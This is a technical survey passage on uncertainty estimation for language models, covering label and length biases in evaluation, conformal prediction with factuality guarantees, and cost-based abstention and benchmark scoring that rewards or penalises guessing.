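Four people graded each of 450 answers to test which measures could be trusted. Two measures that use a language model as judge agreed best with their grades. One prompted a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the other was AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts are consistent. Most measures based on shared words or numerical representations of the text agreed poorly, and some didn't agree at all because of a badly chosen threshold.

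Model judges can still disagree. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) graded answers to AmbigQA, a set of real search questions, many of them ambiguous. A small chat model marked 53% of Qwen3-14B's answers correct, while AlignScore marked 33% correct. In one case, the chat model accepted "2001" when the reference answer was "2001 fiscal year", and AlignScore did not.

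### How answer length distorts the results

Wrong labels don't always spoil a comparison. Let *a* be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and *b* the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. If the labeling mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty estimates, Santilli and colleagues' result simplifies to

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (a+b-1)\,(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

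If *a* and *b* are both 0.9, true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 appear as 0.74 and 0.66. Both values are too low, but the better method still ranks higher.

The ranking of methods can change if errors in the correctness labels and the uncertainty estimates both depend on the same thing, such as length. In a test with 50 short and 50 long answers, where half of each group is correct, length is unrelated to correctness, and a method that rates long answers as uncertain has a true AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose the correctness measure labels all the short answers properly but marks 20 of the 25 correct long answers wrong. Of the 30 answers marked right, 25 are short, and of the 70 marked wrong, 45 are long. The useless method now has a measured AUROC of 0.74.

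Santilli and colleagues found this pattern in practice. Answer length alone performed comparably to established uncertainty methods when the labels came from word overlap or text representations, but ranked last when they came from model judges. Sequence probability benefits from the same bias, because every extra token lowers that probability. The researchers suggest this may explain its high rank in the first LM-Polygraph paper (2023).

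The bias may also affect other results. Kuhn and colleagues, who introduced semantic entropy, used ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3. Duan and colleagues, who proposed weighting tokens by relevance, used ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.5. In their tests, the plain sum of negative log probabilities did better than its length-normalised version, but part of that advantage could come from labels that favour short answers.

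ROUGE-L recall does not depend directly on answer length, but an answer that lists several candidates can score well if one of them is right. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend using a language model as the judge, after checking its grades against human grades on each new task. A judge can also introduce a shared bias, for example if the same model grades the answers and helps compute the uncertainty estimates.

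*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about detecting hallucinations, or made-up content. Word-overlap labels overstated how well detectors worked, and all the detectors did much worse when graded by a model judge that the researchers had checked against human grades. The paper still recommends answer length as a simple and effective warning sign, but length ranked last in Santilli and colleagues' tests with model judges, possibly because they asked for a single brief sentence, so length could vary less. Long answers can also be accurate, so a detector based on length could reject good explanations.

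### Questions with several answers or several meanings

Better labels don't help if the test contains only one kind of question. *Why Don't You Know?*, the 2026 study described earlier, compares 16 methods on 539 triplets, each made up of a question with one answer, a question with several answers and an ambiguous question. Answer lengths were similar across the three types. GPT-5 graded the answers and agreed with a human annotator on at least 98% of those sampled for each question type.

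The table gives prediction rejection ratios averaged over five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1.

| Method | One valid answer | Several valid answers | One answer, plus ambiguous | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Sequence entropy from samples | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| Graph degree | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |
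| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| CoCoA with token entropy | 0.605 | 0.413 | 0.453 | 0.400 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Semantic density, which combines agreement and token probabilities, was the best method when each question had one answer, but not when several answers were valid. On the mixture of all three types, sequence entropy, which averages the negative log probability over several sampled answers, was best. It was only 0.011 ahead of sequence probability, which needs no extra samples. The graph degree, one of the two winners in Ou and colleagues' comparison, did worse than both.

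A short calculation explains the drop when several answers are valid. If a model divides its probability equally among *N* good answers, the negative log probability of each is ln *N*. With twenty desert animals as the good answers, that is about 3.0. A wrong answer to a one-answer question gets the same score if the model gave it a probability of 0.05, so the score can't be used to tell the two cases apart. Measures of agreement have the same problem.

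The effect was strongest in the two most accurate models. For Llama 3.3 70B, the ratio for semantic density fell from 0.814 to 0.320, and the ratio for stated confidence fell from 0.764 to 0.076. In the two weakest models, some of the 16 methods did slightly better with several valid answers, four of them for Llama 3.1 8B and seven for Qwen2.5 14B. The researchers suggest that a small model may know only one of the valid answers and repeat it, while a larger model knows several and varies its choice.

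Results for a single strong model are less precise than they appear in the table. GPT-4.1 got only 28 of the 539 one-answer questions wrong, so its ratio of 0.855 for stated confidence depends on how that method ranked those 28 errors.

Ambiguous questions lower the estimates instead. Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 never asked for clarification, and Llama 3.1 asked most often, on 3.5% of the questions. The test counted an answer to only one reading of a question as wrong, but the models' uncertainty scores were lower for these answers than for ordinary wrong answers. The prompt asked for a short answer and didn't mention clarification, so the models might have asked more often with other instructions.

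The researchers also ran five methods that need only text on two newer models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. All five still did best when every question had one answer. Stated confidence was now the best of the five on the full mixture, with a ratio of 0.542 for GPT-5.4 and 0.422 for GPT-5.6. Its ratio for GPT-5.4 fell only from 0.625 on questions with one answer to 0.475 on questions with several valid answers. The poor average for stated confidence in the table may therefore not apply to current models.

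### What agreement can't reveal

Staliūnaitė and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for these failures, citing a 2025 proof by Tomov and others. It shows that estimates based on agreement between samples or between ensemble members are guaranteed to track gaps in what a model has learned only if there is no aleatoric uncertainty, meaning that the true distribution over answers puts all its probability on one answer. In Tomov and others' experiments on ambiguous questions, the estimates' performance fell almost to chance.

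An example shows why. Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each. If both are equally valid, the model's probabilities match the truth and it has nothing to learn. If only one is valid, half of its probability is on a wrong answer. One can measure the gap between the true probabilities *p*\* and the model's probabilities *p* by

$$\sum_y p^*(y)\,\ln\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}$$

This is 0 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. But the samples look the same in both cases, so their semantic entropy is the same. No calculation on the samples alone can separate the two cases without information about the question, such as how many answers it allows.

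Staliūnaitė and colleagues also cite more positive evidence. A 2025 study by Yang and others found that entropy and agreement remained useful when questions had several answers, although stated confidence became much less reliable. The proof means that an estimate isn't guaranteed to work, but it can still work on a test set where most of the disagreement comes from missing knowledge.

### Adding an estimate of ambiguity

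If ambiguity weakens the link between uncertainty and error, it should help to estimate ambiguity separately. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained a classifier to give the probability *â* that a question is ambiguous. They also trained two small networks to predict errors from the uncertainty scores *x*, one for unambiguous questions and one for ambiguous ones, and combined their outputs:

$$\hat{c} = (1-\hat{a})\,E_u(x) + \hat{a}\,E_a(x)$$

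The table gives prediction rejection ratios for Qwen3-14B. The last column replaces *â* with the ambiguity labels in the data. TriviaQA is a standard set of trivia questions, about 16% of which are ambiguous according to Staliūnaitė and colleagues.

| Questions and uncertainty scores | No ambiguity signal | Predicted ambiguity | Labelled ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
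| AmbigQA, six scores combined | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA, mutual information | 0.204 | 0.568 | 0.196 |
| TriviaQA, six scores combined | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

Predicted ambiguity improved every row, but ambiguity itself probably accounts for only part of the gain. The mutual information score, which compares answers over several rounds of prompting, improved greatly with predicted ambiguity but not at all with the labels. The classifier also wasn't very accurate, with an AUROC of 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability is more informative than a yes-or-no label. Alternatively, the classifier's output may reflect other information about errors, since the features they describe include hidden states and statistics of the sampled answers. That would also explain why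 it added so little when all six scores were already available.

The figures are also somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose their settings using the same questions on which they report results. The gains from the labels, 0.020 to 0.050 on AmbigQA, are a more conservative estimate of how much knowing about ambiguity helps.

### The methods side by side

In the table below, the cost is the computation needed beyond generating the answer itself.

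| Method | Access needed | Extra cost | Strength | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Token probabilities | Almost none | Short answers with one correct form | Long answers, varied wording |
| Relevance-weighted tokens | Token probabilities | A small extra network | Ignores words that only affect style | Can't add up different wordings |
| Semantic entropy | Text; token probabilities optional | Often ten answers, plus comparisons | Groups answers by meaning | Repeated errors, several valid answers |
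| Graph measures | Text | Several answers, plus comparisons | Allow for partial agreement | As for semantic entropy; weak on trivia for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Semantic density, CoCoA | Token probabilities | Several answers, plus comparisons | Questions with one valid answer | Large drop when several answers are valid |
| Adapter ensembles, Bayesian methods | Weights | Often training, plus several passes | Calibration with little training data | Errors that all versions share |
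| Probes | Hidden states | Labelled answers and training, then almost none | Catch some repeated errors | Unfamiliar tasks |
| Attention-based score (RAUQ) | Attention weights and token probabilities | Almost none | Needs no labelled answers | Common misconceptions, long answers |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short extra prompt | Can work well if the model judges its answers well | Near chance on trivia for small Llama models |
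| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens | Works with any chatbot; best of five on mixed questions for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 | Values bunched near 100%; several valid answers |

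## Prediction sets and error limits with statistical guarantees

Conformal prediction can turn any of the estimates compared so far into a limit on how often a system will be wrong, which none of them provides alone. It returns a set of answers instead of one, and makes the set large enough to contain the correct answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Researchers call this probability coverage, but in work on declining to answer, the same word means the share of questions answered. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing conformal prediction in the late 1990s.

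### Split conformal prediction

The most common version, split conformal prediction, works with any finished model. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the procedure:

1. Choose a score that is high when an answer fits the question badly, such as one minus the answer's probability.
2. Take *n* labelled examples that the model has not trained on, and compute the score of the correct answer to each.
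3. Choose an error limit α and sort the scores from low to high. The threshold is the score in position *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new question, return every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 examples and an error limit of 10%, *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the system returns every option with a probability of at least 0.15.

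| Question | A | B | C | D | Set returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | A |
| Harder | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.06 | A, B |
| Very hard | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.19 | A, B, C, D |

A larger prediction set indicates that the model is more uncertain, so a robot, for example, can ask for help when its set contains several actions.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof needs only one assumption, exchangeability, which means that every order of the 99 labelled examples and the new one is equally probable. Independent random draws from one source satisfy it. If we also knew the score of the correct answer to the new question and sorted all 100 scores, the new score would be equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions, provided there were no ties.

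If it is in one of the first 90, at most 89 of the other scores are below it. It is then below the 90th smallest of them, and the set contains the correct answer. If it is in one of the last ten, at least 90 of the others are below it, and the set misses the correct answer. The chance of success is therefore 90/100. In general,

$$P(\text{set contains the correct answer}) = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

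Ties can only raise this probability.

The proof does not depend on the quality of the model or the score, but the usefulness of the sets does. If the scores were random numbers, each option would enter the set with a probability of about 0.9, so the set for a four-option question would contain about 3.6 options on average. Only the order of the scores matters, so applying the same increasing function to all of them leaves the sets unchanged.

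A stricter limit requires more calibration examples, at least nine for a 10% limit and at least 99 for a 1% limit. With eight examples and a 10% limit, *k* is 9, but there is no ninth score, so the system has to return every option. The examples must also be new to the model. If a language model memorised the calibration questions in pretraining, its scores on them will be lower than on new questions, and the threshold will be too low.

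### What the 90% refers to

The 90% coverage is an average over the random choice of both the calibration examples and the new question. Someone who deploys a system usually calibrates it once, and that calibration set may give coverage below 90%. With 99 calibration examples, the true coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across calibration sets.

The guarantee also doesn't apply to a particular question or type of question. Suppose 80% of questions are easy and 20% are hard, and the sets contain the correct answer for 95% of the easy questions but only 70% of the hard ones. The overall coverage is 90%, as guaranteed, but someone who asks only hard questions gets a set without the correct answer 30% of the time. Similarly, sets with a single option may be wrong more than 10% of the time if larger sets are wrong rarely enough to keep the overall error rate at 10%.

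A different score can reduce such differences. Angelopoulos and Bates note that scoring each answer by one minus its probability gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy ones too often. Adaptive prediction sets instead score each answer by adding its probability to those of all the more probable answers. For the harder question in the table, A scores 0.52, B 0.83, C 0.94 and D 1.

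Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, explain that no method can guarantee coverage for every individual input without either strong assumptions or sets too large to be informative. A method can guarantee coverage for groups defined in advance. The simplest way is to calibrate each group separately, which leaves fewer examples for each.

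### Sampling until the set is large enough

An open question has too many possible answers to score them all, so Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, build the prediction set by sampling. The model writes answers one at a time, and the system discards any answer whose length-normalised probability is too low or that closely resembles one already in the set. Sampling stops when confidence in the set is high enough, or after 20 samples. One measure of it is the highest probability of any answer in the set.

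This procedure requires choosing three thresholds, one each for probability, similarity and stopping. The researchers run many combinations on the calibration examples and count the failures, which are the examples where the set contains no acceptable answer. They keep a combination only if one with a failure rate above the chosen limit would be unlikely to produce so few failures. Suppose the limit is 10% and there are 100 examples. A combination with a true failure rate of 10% would have a 2.4% chance of four or fewer failures and a 5.8% chance of five or fewer. At a significance level of 5%, a combination therefore passes if it has at most four failures. The researchers test the combinations in a fixed order and stop at the first that doesn't pass, which keeps the chance of wrongly accepting any of them below 5%.

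The resulting guarantee is that, with a probability of at least 95% over the choice of calibration examples, the sets contain an acceptable answer for at least 90% of new inputs. Unlike the ordinary guarantee, this one allows for an unlucky calibration set, which requires more caution. To certify a failure limit of 10%, the observed failure rate can be at most 4% with 100 calibration examples, or about 8% with 1,000.

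Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, and the average failure rate never exceeded the limit. On trivia, rules that used the answers' probabilities produced sets less than half the size of those produced by drawing a fixed number of samples, averaged over the limits tested. On the two tasks with longer texts, the two approaches produced sets of comparable size.

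Some error limits cannot be met. If 20 samples per question contain no acceptable answer for 15% of the questions, no stopping rule can lower the failure rate to 10%, and the procedure returns no valid thresholds. More samples may help, but not with errors that the model repeats every time.

### Removing claims until the rest is reliable

A doctor who wants one X-ray report may have little use for a set of five. The method in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) returns a single text and makes it less specific where necessary. For example, "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" covers a set of more precise answers, because it is true whichever town or farm in Kentucky was his birthplace. The method splits an answer into separate claims, scores how likely each is to be true, and deletes those with low scores.

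To calibrate the method, people label the claims in *n* answers as true or false. For each answer, they record the score of the highest-scoring false claim, or the lowest possible score if every claim is true. The threshold is again the value in position *k*, and the system keeps only claims that score above it. Suppose nine answers give the values 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. For an error limit of 20%, *k* is 8, so the system deletes every claim with a score of 0.7 or less. For a limit of 10%, *k* is 9, so it deletes every claim with a score of 0.9 or less. By the same proof as before, at least 80% of new answers will contain no false claims under the first limit, and at least 90% under the second.

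Mohri and Hashimoto applied this to GPT-4. They scored each claim by how many of five further answers also contained it.

| Questions | Answers without a false claim, before | After | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | about 25% | about 80% | about half |
| Google search questions | about 75% | about 90% | about a quarter |
| Mathematics | about 75% | about 90% | about 10% |

A biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, for instance, lost the date and place of birth and three nominations for an award, but kept the main facts of his career. The figures in each row are based on only 50 labelled answers. When the researchers repeatedly calibrated on one half and tested on the other, the results had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, partly because the test halves were so small.

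Deleting individual claims works less well for reasoning, where a later step may make no sense without an earlier one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) presents a method that records the dependencies between steps and filters connected groups of steps.

The guarantee still holds only on average over topics. Cherian and colleagues applied Mohri and Hashimoto's method to biographies by GPT-3.5 Turbo, allowing up to three false claims in each, and found that its error rate varied with how many people had viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. Their own method lets the threshold depend on the number of views. It met the limit in every page-view group by keeping more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones. Calibrating each group separately would have been difficult, since the least-viewed group contained only 1.5% of the biographies, or about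 88 of the 5,890 calibration examples.

### Limits on other kinds of error

Some errors are a matter of degree. If a system lists the diagnoses in a medical record, its user may want to limit the average share that it misses. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend conformal prediction to such losses. A setting λ controls how cautious the system is, and the loss must never rise as λ increases. In the medical example, a higher λ means a longer list. If *R*(λ) is the average loss on the *n* calibration examples and *B* is the largest possible loss, the method chooses the smallest λ for which

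$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,R(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The second term accounts for the worst possible loss on the new example. Even with that loss, the average over all *n* + 1 examples is within the limit, so by exchangeability the expected loss on the new example is too. With 99 calibration examples, a limit of 10% and a largest loss of 1, the average calibration loss can be at most 9/99. If the loss is 1 when the set misses the correct answer and 0 otherwise, this allows nine misses, so the threshold is again the 90th smallest score. In a test on medical images with a limit of 10% on the share of polyp pixels missed, the average share missed over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%.

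The condition on the loss rules out some natural choices, such as the share of an answer's claims that are false. If one of three claims is false, this share is a third, but deleting a true claim raises it to a half, so a stricter filter can make the loss worse. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that with such losses, the procedure can produce an expected loss close to the maximum. Replacing each example's loss with its highest loss at that setting or any stricter one restores the guarantee, but makes the system more cautious than necessary.

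*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares the remedy of assuming the worst for each example with a milder one that corrects only the average loss. The milder remedy's guarantee holds only as the amount of calibration data approaches infinity. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two steps. A loss that never rises makes the procedure stable, roughly meaning that adding or removing one example can't change the result much, and stability guarantees the error limit. A loss that sometimes rises can therefore still have a guarantee if one can establish stability in another way.

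### Large sets and empty answers

A system can meet its error limit but remove so much that its answers are no longer useful. Cherian and colleagues filtered GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to medical questions with a 10% error limit, scoring claims by how often they recurred in other sampled answers. The filter kept 24% of the claims on average, and it removed nearly all of an answer about how often people need a shingles vaccine. A learned combination of four scores raised the average to 39%.

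The researchers' other remedy is to keep the text and accept a weaker guarantee. The system aims to keep at least 70% of the claims in each answer and reports the probability that none of the kept claims is false. These probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the observed rates. For the vaccine answer the probability was 63%, which may well be too low for a medical question. The method also needs extra labelled data to learn what level each question requires, and a reader still doesn't know which claims are doubtful.

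An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success under the usual measure. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore also measured how often any claims remained after filtering and whether they were enough to answer the question. They tested models that had received a reference text with each question. At strict error limits, many of the filtered answers were empty or uninformative.

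The obvious remedy is better scores, which don't require a larger model. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters scored claims as usefully as one with 32 billion. A small entailment model that compared each claim with the reference text did at least as well as prompted language models. Chen and colleagues report that it used over 100 times less computation, but their own estimates imply about 29 times less than gpt-oss-20b and 67 times less than Qwen3-8B. An entailment model can only be used when there is a reliable text to check claims against.

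In *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, Ashby, Nguyen and Luo reviewed 106 studies of conformal methods for language models. On average, methods that use only text, such as those that measure agreement between samples, gave smaller prediction sets and came closer to the target coverage than methods that use token probabilities, especially on open-ended questions. Ashby and colleagues had expected the methods that use token probabilities to give smaller sets. The averages combine different models, tasks and error limits, so they are weak evidence about any particular system.

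### Inputs unlike the calibration examples

Exchangeability fails when new questions differ systematically from the calibration examples. Even a change in the mix of questions can push coverage below its target, just as it can make probabilities adjusted by temperature scaling or isotonic regression inaccurate. If the share of hard questions in the earlier example rises from 20% to 50%, coverage falls from 90% to 82.5%.

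Chen and colleagues caused such failures on purpose. When they calibrated the filter on claims written by GPT-4 and used it on answers from Qwen3-4B, the share of answers without false claims could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some of the true claims in new answers with plausible false ones. Including the same proportion of false claims in the calibration data restored the guarantee but left far more answers empty. This remedy also requires knowing how common the false claims will be, because the share stayed far below the target when the calibration data contained too few of them.

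If only the mix of inputs changes, one can weight the calibration examples to match the new mix. In the example above, each hard question would count 2.5 times and each easy one 0.625 times, so that each group has half the total weight. The threshold is then a weighted quantile. This assumes that the distribution of scores within each type of question is unchanged and that the weights can be estimated. Text rarely falls into such clear categories, so the method in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates weights from how similar prompts are in meaning. On MMLU, its coverage was consistently better than the standard method's when the test subjects differed from the calibration subjects. Weighting cannot help with types of question that are missing from the calibration data.

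Adaptive conformal inference is another option when inputs keep changing. It makes the threshold more conservative after each error and less conservative after each success. It requires quick feedback on whether answers were right, and it controls only the long-run error rate. Conversations are also difficult to cover, and Quach and colleagues exclude them from their guarantee because each prompt depends on the earlier ones.

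### Labels that are wrong

The error limit applies to whatever the calibration labels measure. In Quach and colleagues' test on X-ray reports, a report counted as acceptable if an automatic classifier gave it the same 14 labels as a radiologist's report. The guarantee therefore covers only whether the classifier's labels match, and a radiologist might still object to the text.

Quach and colleagues prove that if the test used for labeling is strict, accepting only answers that really are acceptable, the true failure rate still meets the limit. A strict test can make the sets larger, because the system keeps sampling after it has found a good answer in an unexpected wording. A lenient test weakens the guarantee. If 5% of the sets that pass the test contain no acceptable answer, the share of sets with an acceptable answer is 85.5% rather than the nominal 90%. The proof for strict tests doesn't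 apply to word overlap, which Quach and colleagues used for news summaries, because word overlap can both accept bad answers and reject good ones.

Language models can label claims cheaply, but they make mistakes. Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo judge medical claims against reference answers, many of which a language model had also written. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled every claim by hand because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels from crowd workers. Labelling by hand limited them to 50 answers for each type of question, and small calibration sets make the true error rate less predictable.

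## Answering, declining or handing over

A 10% error limit counts all errors equally, even though a wrong answer in a pub quiz loses one point and a wrong drug dose can kill someone. A system that may decline to answer therefore needs a threshold that depends on how serious an error would be. Researchers use the term "selective prediction" for systems that may decline to answer.

### A threshold from the costs

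The basic rule is older than language models. C. K. Chow analysed the option to reject an input in a 1970 paper on pattern recognition, which *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) and other recent work still cite. Suppose a right answer is worth *R*, a wrong one *W*, and declining *D*. An answer with a chance *p* of being right is worth *pR* + (1 − *p*)*W* on average. This is at least as good as declining when

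$$p \ge \frac{D-W}{R-W}$$

If a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −*t*/(1 − *t*), the threshold is simply *t*:

$$\frac{t/(1-t)}{1+t/(1-t)} = t$$

As in training, a penalty of 3 points per error gives a threshold of 0.75, and a penalty of 9 points gives 0.9.

In the ten-answer example from the start, four of the five answers with a confidence of 0.9 were right, as were two of the five with a confidence of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.75, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, so answering all ten questions scores 6 − 12 = −6, which is worse than the 0 for answering none. Answering only the five with a confidence of 0.9 scores 4 − 3 = +1.

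The rule assumes that confidence is close to the true chance of being right. Here the confidences were too high, so the table compares them with the corrected values of 0.8 and 0.4.

| Threshold | Cost of an error | Answer everything | Rule with original confidences | Rule with corrected confidences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | +2 | +2 | +3 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −6 | +1 | +1 |
| 0.85 | 5.7 | −16.7 | −1.7 | 0 |

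Overconfidence does harm when the threshold falls between the stated confidence and the true chance of being correct. At a threshold of 0.85, the system answers five questions that it should decline. At 0.75, overconfidence does no harm because the stated confidences and the true chances lead to the same decisions. Underconfidence makes a system decline questions it should answer.

An operator who doesn't want to rely on the values can try many cutoffs on labelled validation answers and keep the one with the highest total score. This works with any uncertainty estimate, and the methods in the previous section can add a guarantee. But the cutoff may be wrong for questions unlike those in the validation set.

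In 2020, Amita Kamath, Robin Jia and Percy Liang took a model trained to answer questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and tested it on a mixture of familiar questions and questions from other collections. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar ones, so its probabilities were a poor guide to when it should decline. They then trained a separate classifier to predict the model's errors, using some unfamiliar questions from a collection that was not in the test. With this classifier, the system could answer 56% of the questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 48% using the model's own probabilities.

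### One score for all thresholds

A test designer usually doesn't know what errors will cost each user. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, therefore average the score over all thresholds from 0 to 1, giving each the same weight. They call the result the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS). A system with confidence *s* answers whenever the threshold is at most *s*. A right answer earns 1 point at each of those thresholds, so its average over all thresholds is *s*. A wrong answer earns

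$$-\int_0^s \frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = s + \ln(1-s)$$

A wrong answer therefore scores −0.32 at a confidence of 0.6, −1.40 at 0.9 and −3.62 at 0.99. If an answer has a true chance *p* of being right, its expected score is

$$s + (1-p)\ln(1-s)$$

which is highest when *s* = *p*. For the ten answers, the average score is 0.245 with the original confidences and 0.286 with the corrected ones. A model that always stated a confidence of 0 would score 0, so a negative BAS means that, averaged over these thresholds, declining every question would have been better.

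Wu and colleagues asked twelve models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, to state their confidence on three kinds of question. All the scores were positive on MedQA, which has multiple-choice medical questions. On SimpleQA, which has short factual questions, all twelve models scored below zero, from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o-mini, and their expected calibration error was between 49% and 84%. Scores on competition mathematics ranged from −6.52 to 0.57.

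A few very confident errors can dominate the BAS. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and the medium-sized Mistral model had nearly the same calibration error (68% and 69%) and area under the risk-coverage curve. But Llama stated a confidence near 100% for more of its wrong answers, so its BAS was −2.97, compared with −1.26 for Mistral.

The researchers also tried two remedies on SimpleQA. One was to ask for three candidate answers, each with a probability, and keep the most probable. The other was isotonic regression.

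| Model | BAS when asked directly | BAS with three candidates | BAS after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −3.86 | −0.42 | 0.00 |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.66 | −0.22 | 0.00 |
| Grok-3 Mini | −0.86 | −0.50 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.97 | −0.25 | 0.02 |
| Phi-4 | −3.63 | −0.61 | 0.00 |

Recalibration with isotonic regression removed nearly all the harm but added little benefit. Llama 3.3 answered 19.4% of the questions correctly. After recalibration it scored 0.02, the same as it would have scored by stating 19.4% confidence every time, so the recalibrated confidences barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

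The equal weighting is also a strong assumption. It gives thresholds between 0.98 and 0.99, where the penalty for an error is 49 to 99 points, as much weight as thresholds between 0.50 and 0.51. Wu and colleagues let users choose other weights. They also found that BAS was highly correlated with the ordinary logarithmic score, because most of the models' miscalibration was overconfidence, which both scores penalize heavily.

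### Tests that allow "I don't know"

BAS turns stated confidence into hypothetical decisions, while other tests let the model decline and count how often it does. AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al., 2025) combines 20 data sets and includes questions that leave out necessary information, rest on a false premise or need more recent data than the model has. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) reports AbstentionBench's main finding, that training models to reason made them on average 24% worse at declining, even in subjects covered by that training. This average comes from only two pairs of models.

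Ravikumar connects this finding to a 2026 study by Yin and others on models that can call outside tools, such as a search engine. In that study, reinforcement learning on school mathematics made models more likely to call unavailable tools, even though the training involved no tools. A likely explanation is that training that always rewards a final result teaches models a general habit of producing one.

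AA-Omniscience tests whether models know when they lack a fact. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 short-answer questions on 42 topics, from law to software. The model works without search and gets an instruction to answer only if it is confident. If *c* answers are correct and *i* are incorrect out of *n* questions, the score is

$$100 \times \frac{c-i}{n}$$

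A wrong answer loses as many points as a correct answer gains, and partly correct answers and refusals score zero, so the best confidence threshold for answering is 0.5. The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't fully correct, including refusals.

In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs the test, was reporting much higher accuracy on the same version. The numbers of wrong answers, the last two scores in the table and the hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus were calculated from the published figures.

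| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 31% | 49% | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | 65.4% | 22.0% | 63.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 67.2% | 23.8% | 72.6% | 43 |

The newer models score higher because they answer more questions correctly. On the questions they can't answer correctly, they guess more often than Claude 4.1 Opus did, although those questions may also be harder. Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 percentage points more correct answers than Fable 5 and 1.8 points more wrong ones, so their scores were level. With a 3-point penalty for each error, Fable 5 would score about −1 and Fable 5.1 about −4. The models might have declined more often if the instruction had stated that penalty.

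The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), removes questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% accuracy and a score of 67. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, and would still score about 43 if each error subtracted 3 points. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, and LFM3-1.7B is third with 8%. A low rate doesn't show that a model is useful, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

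### Do scoreboards reward guessing?

Kalai and colleagues' 2025 argument about right-or-wrong rewards applies to published rankings as well as training. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 80 of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options. The first declines the remaining 20. The second guesses and gets five of them right, so it ranks higher, with 85 points to 80, although it gives 15 wrong answers. If each wrong answer subtracted a point, the second model would score 70 and rank lower.

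Ravikumar lists MMLU and three other well-known tests on which declining earns nothing. Faulty questions make the problem worse, because a model that declines one scores lower than a model that gives the wrong answer marked as correct. An earlier check estimated that 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors. Ravikumar reports that Kalai and colleagues want the main tests rescored, with models tested at several stated confidence thresholds.

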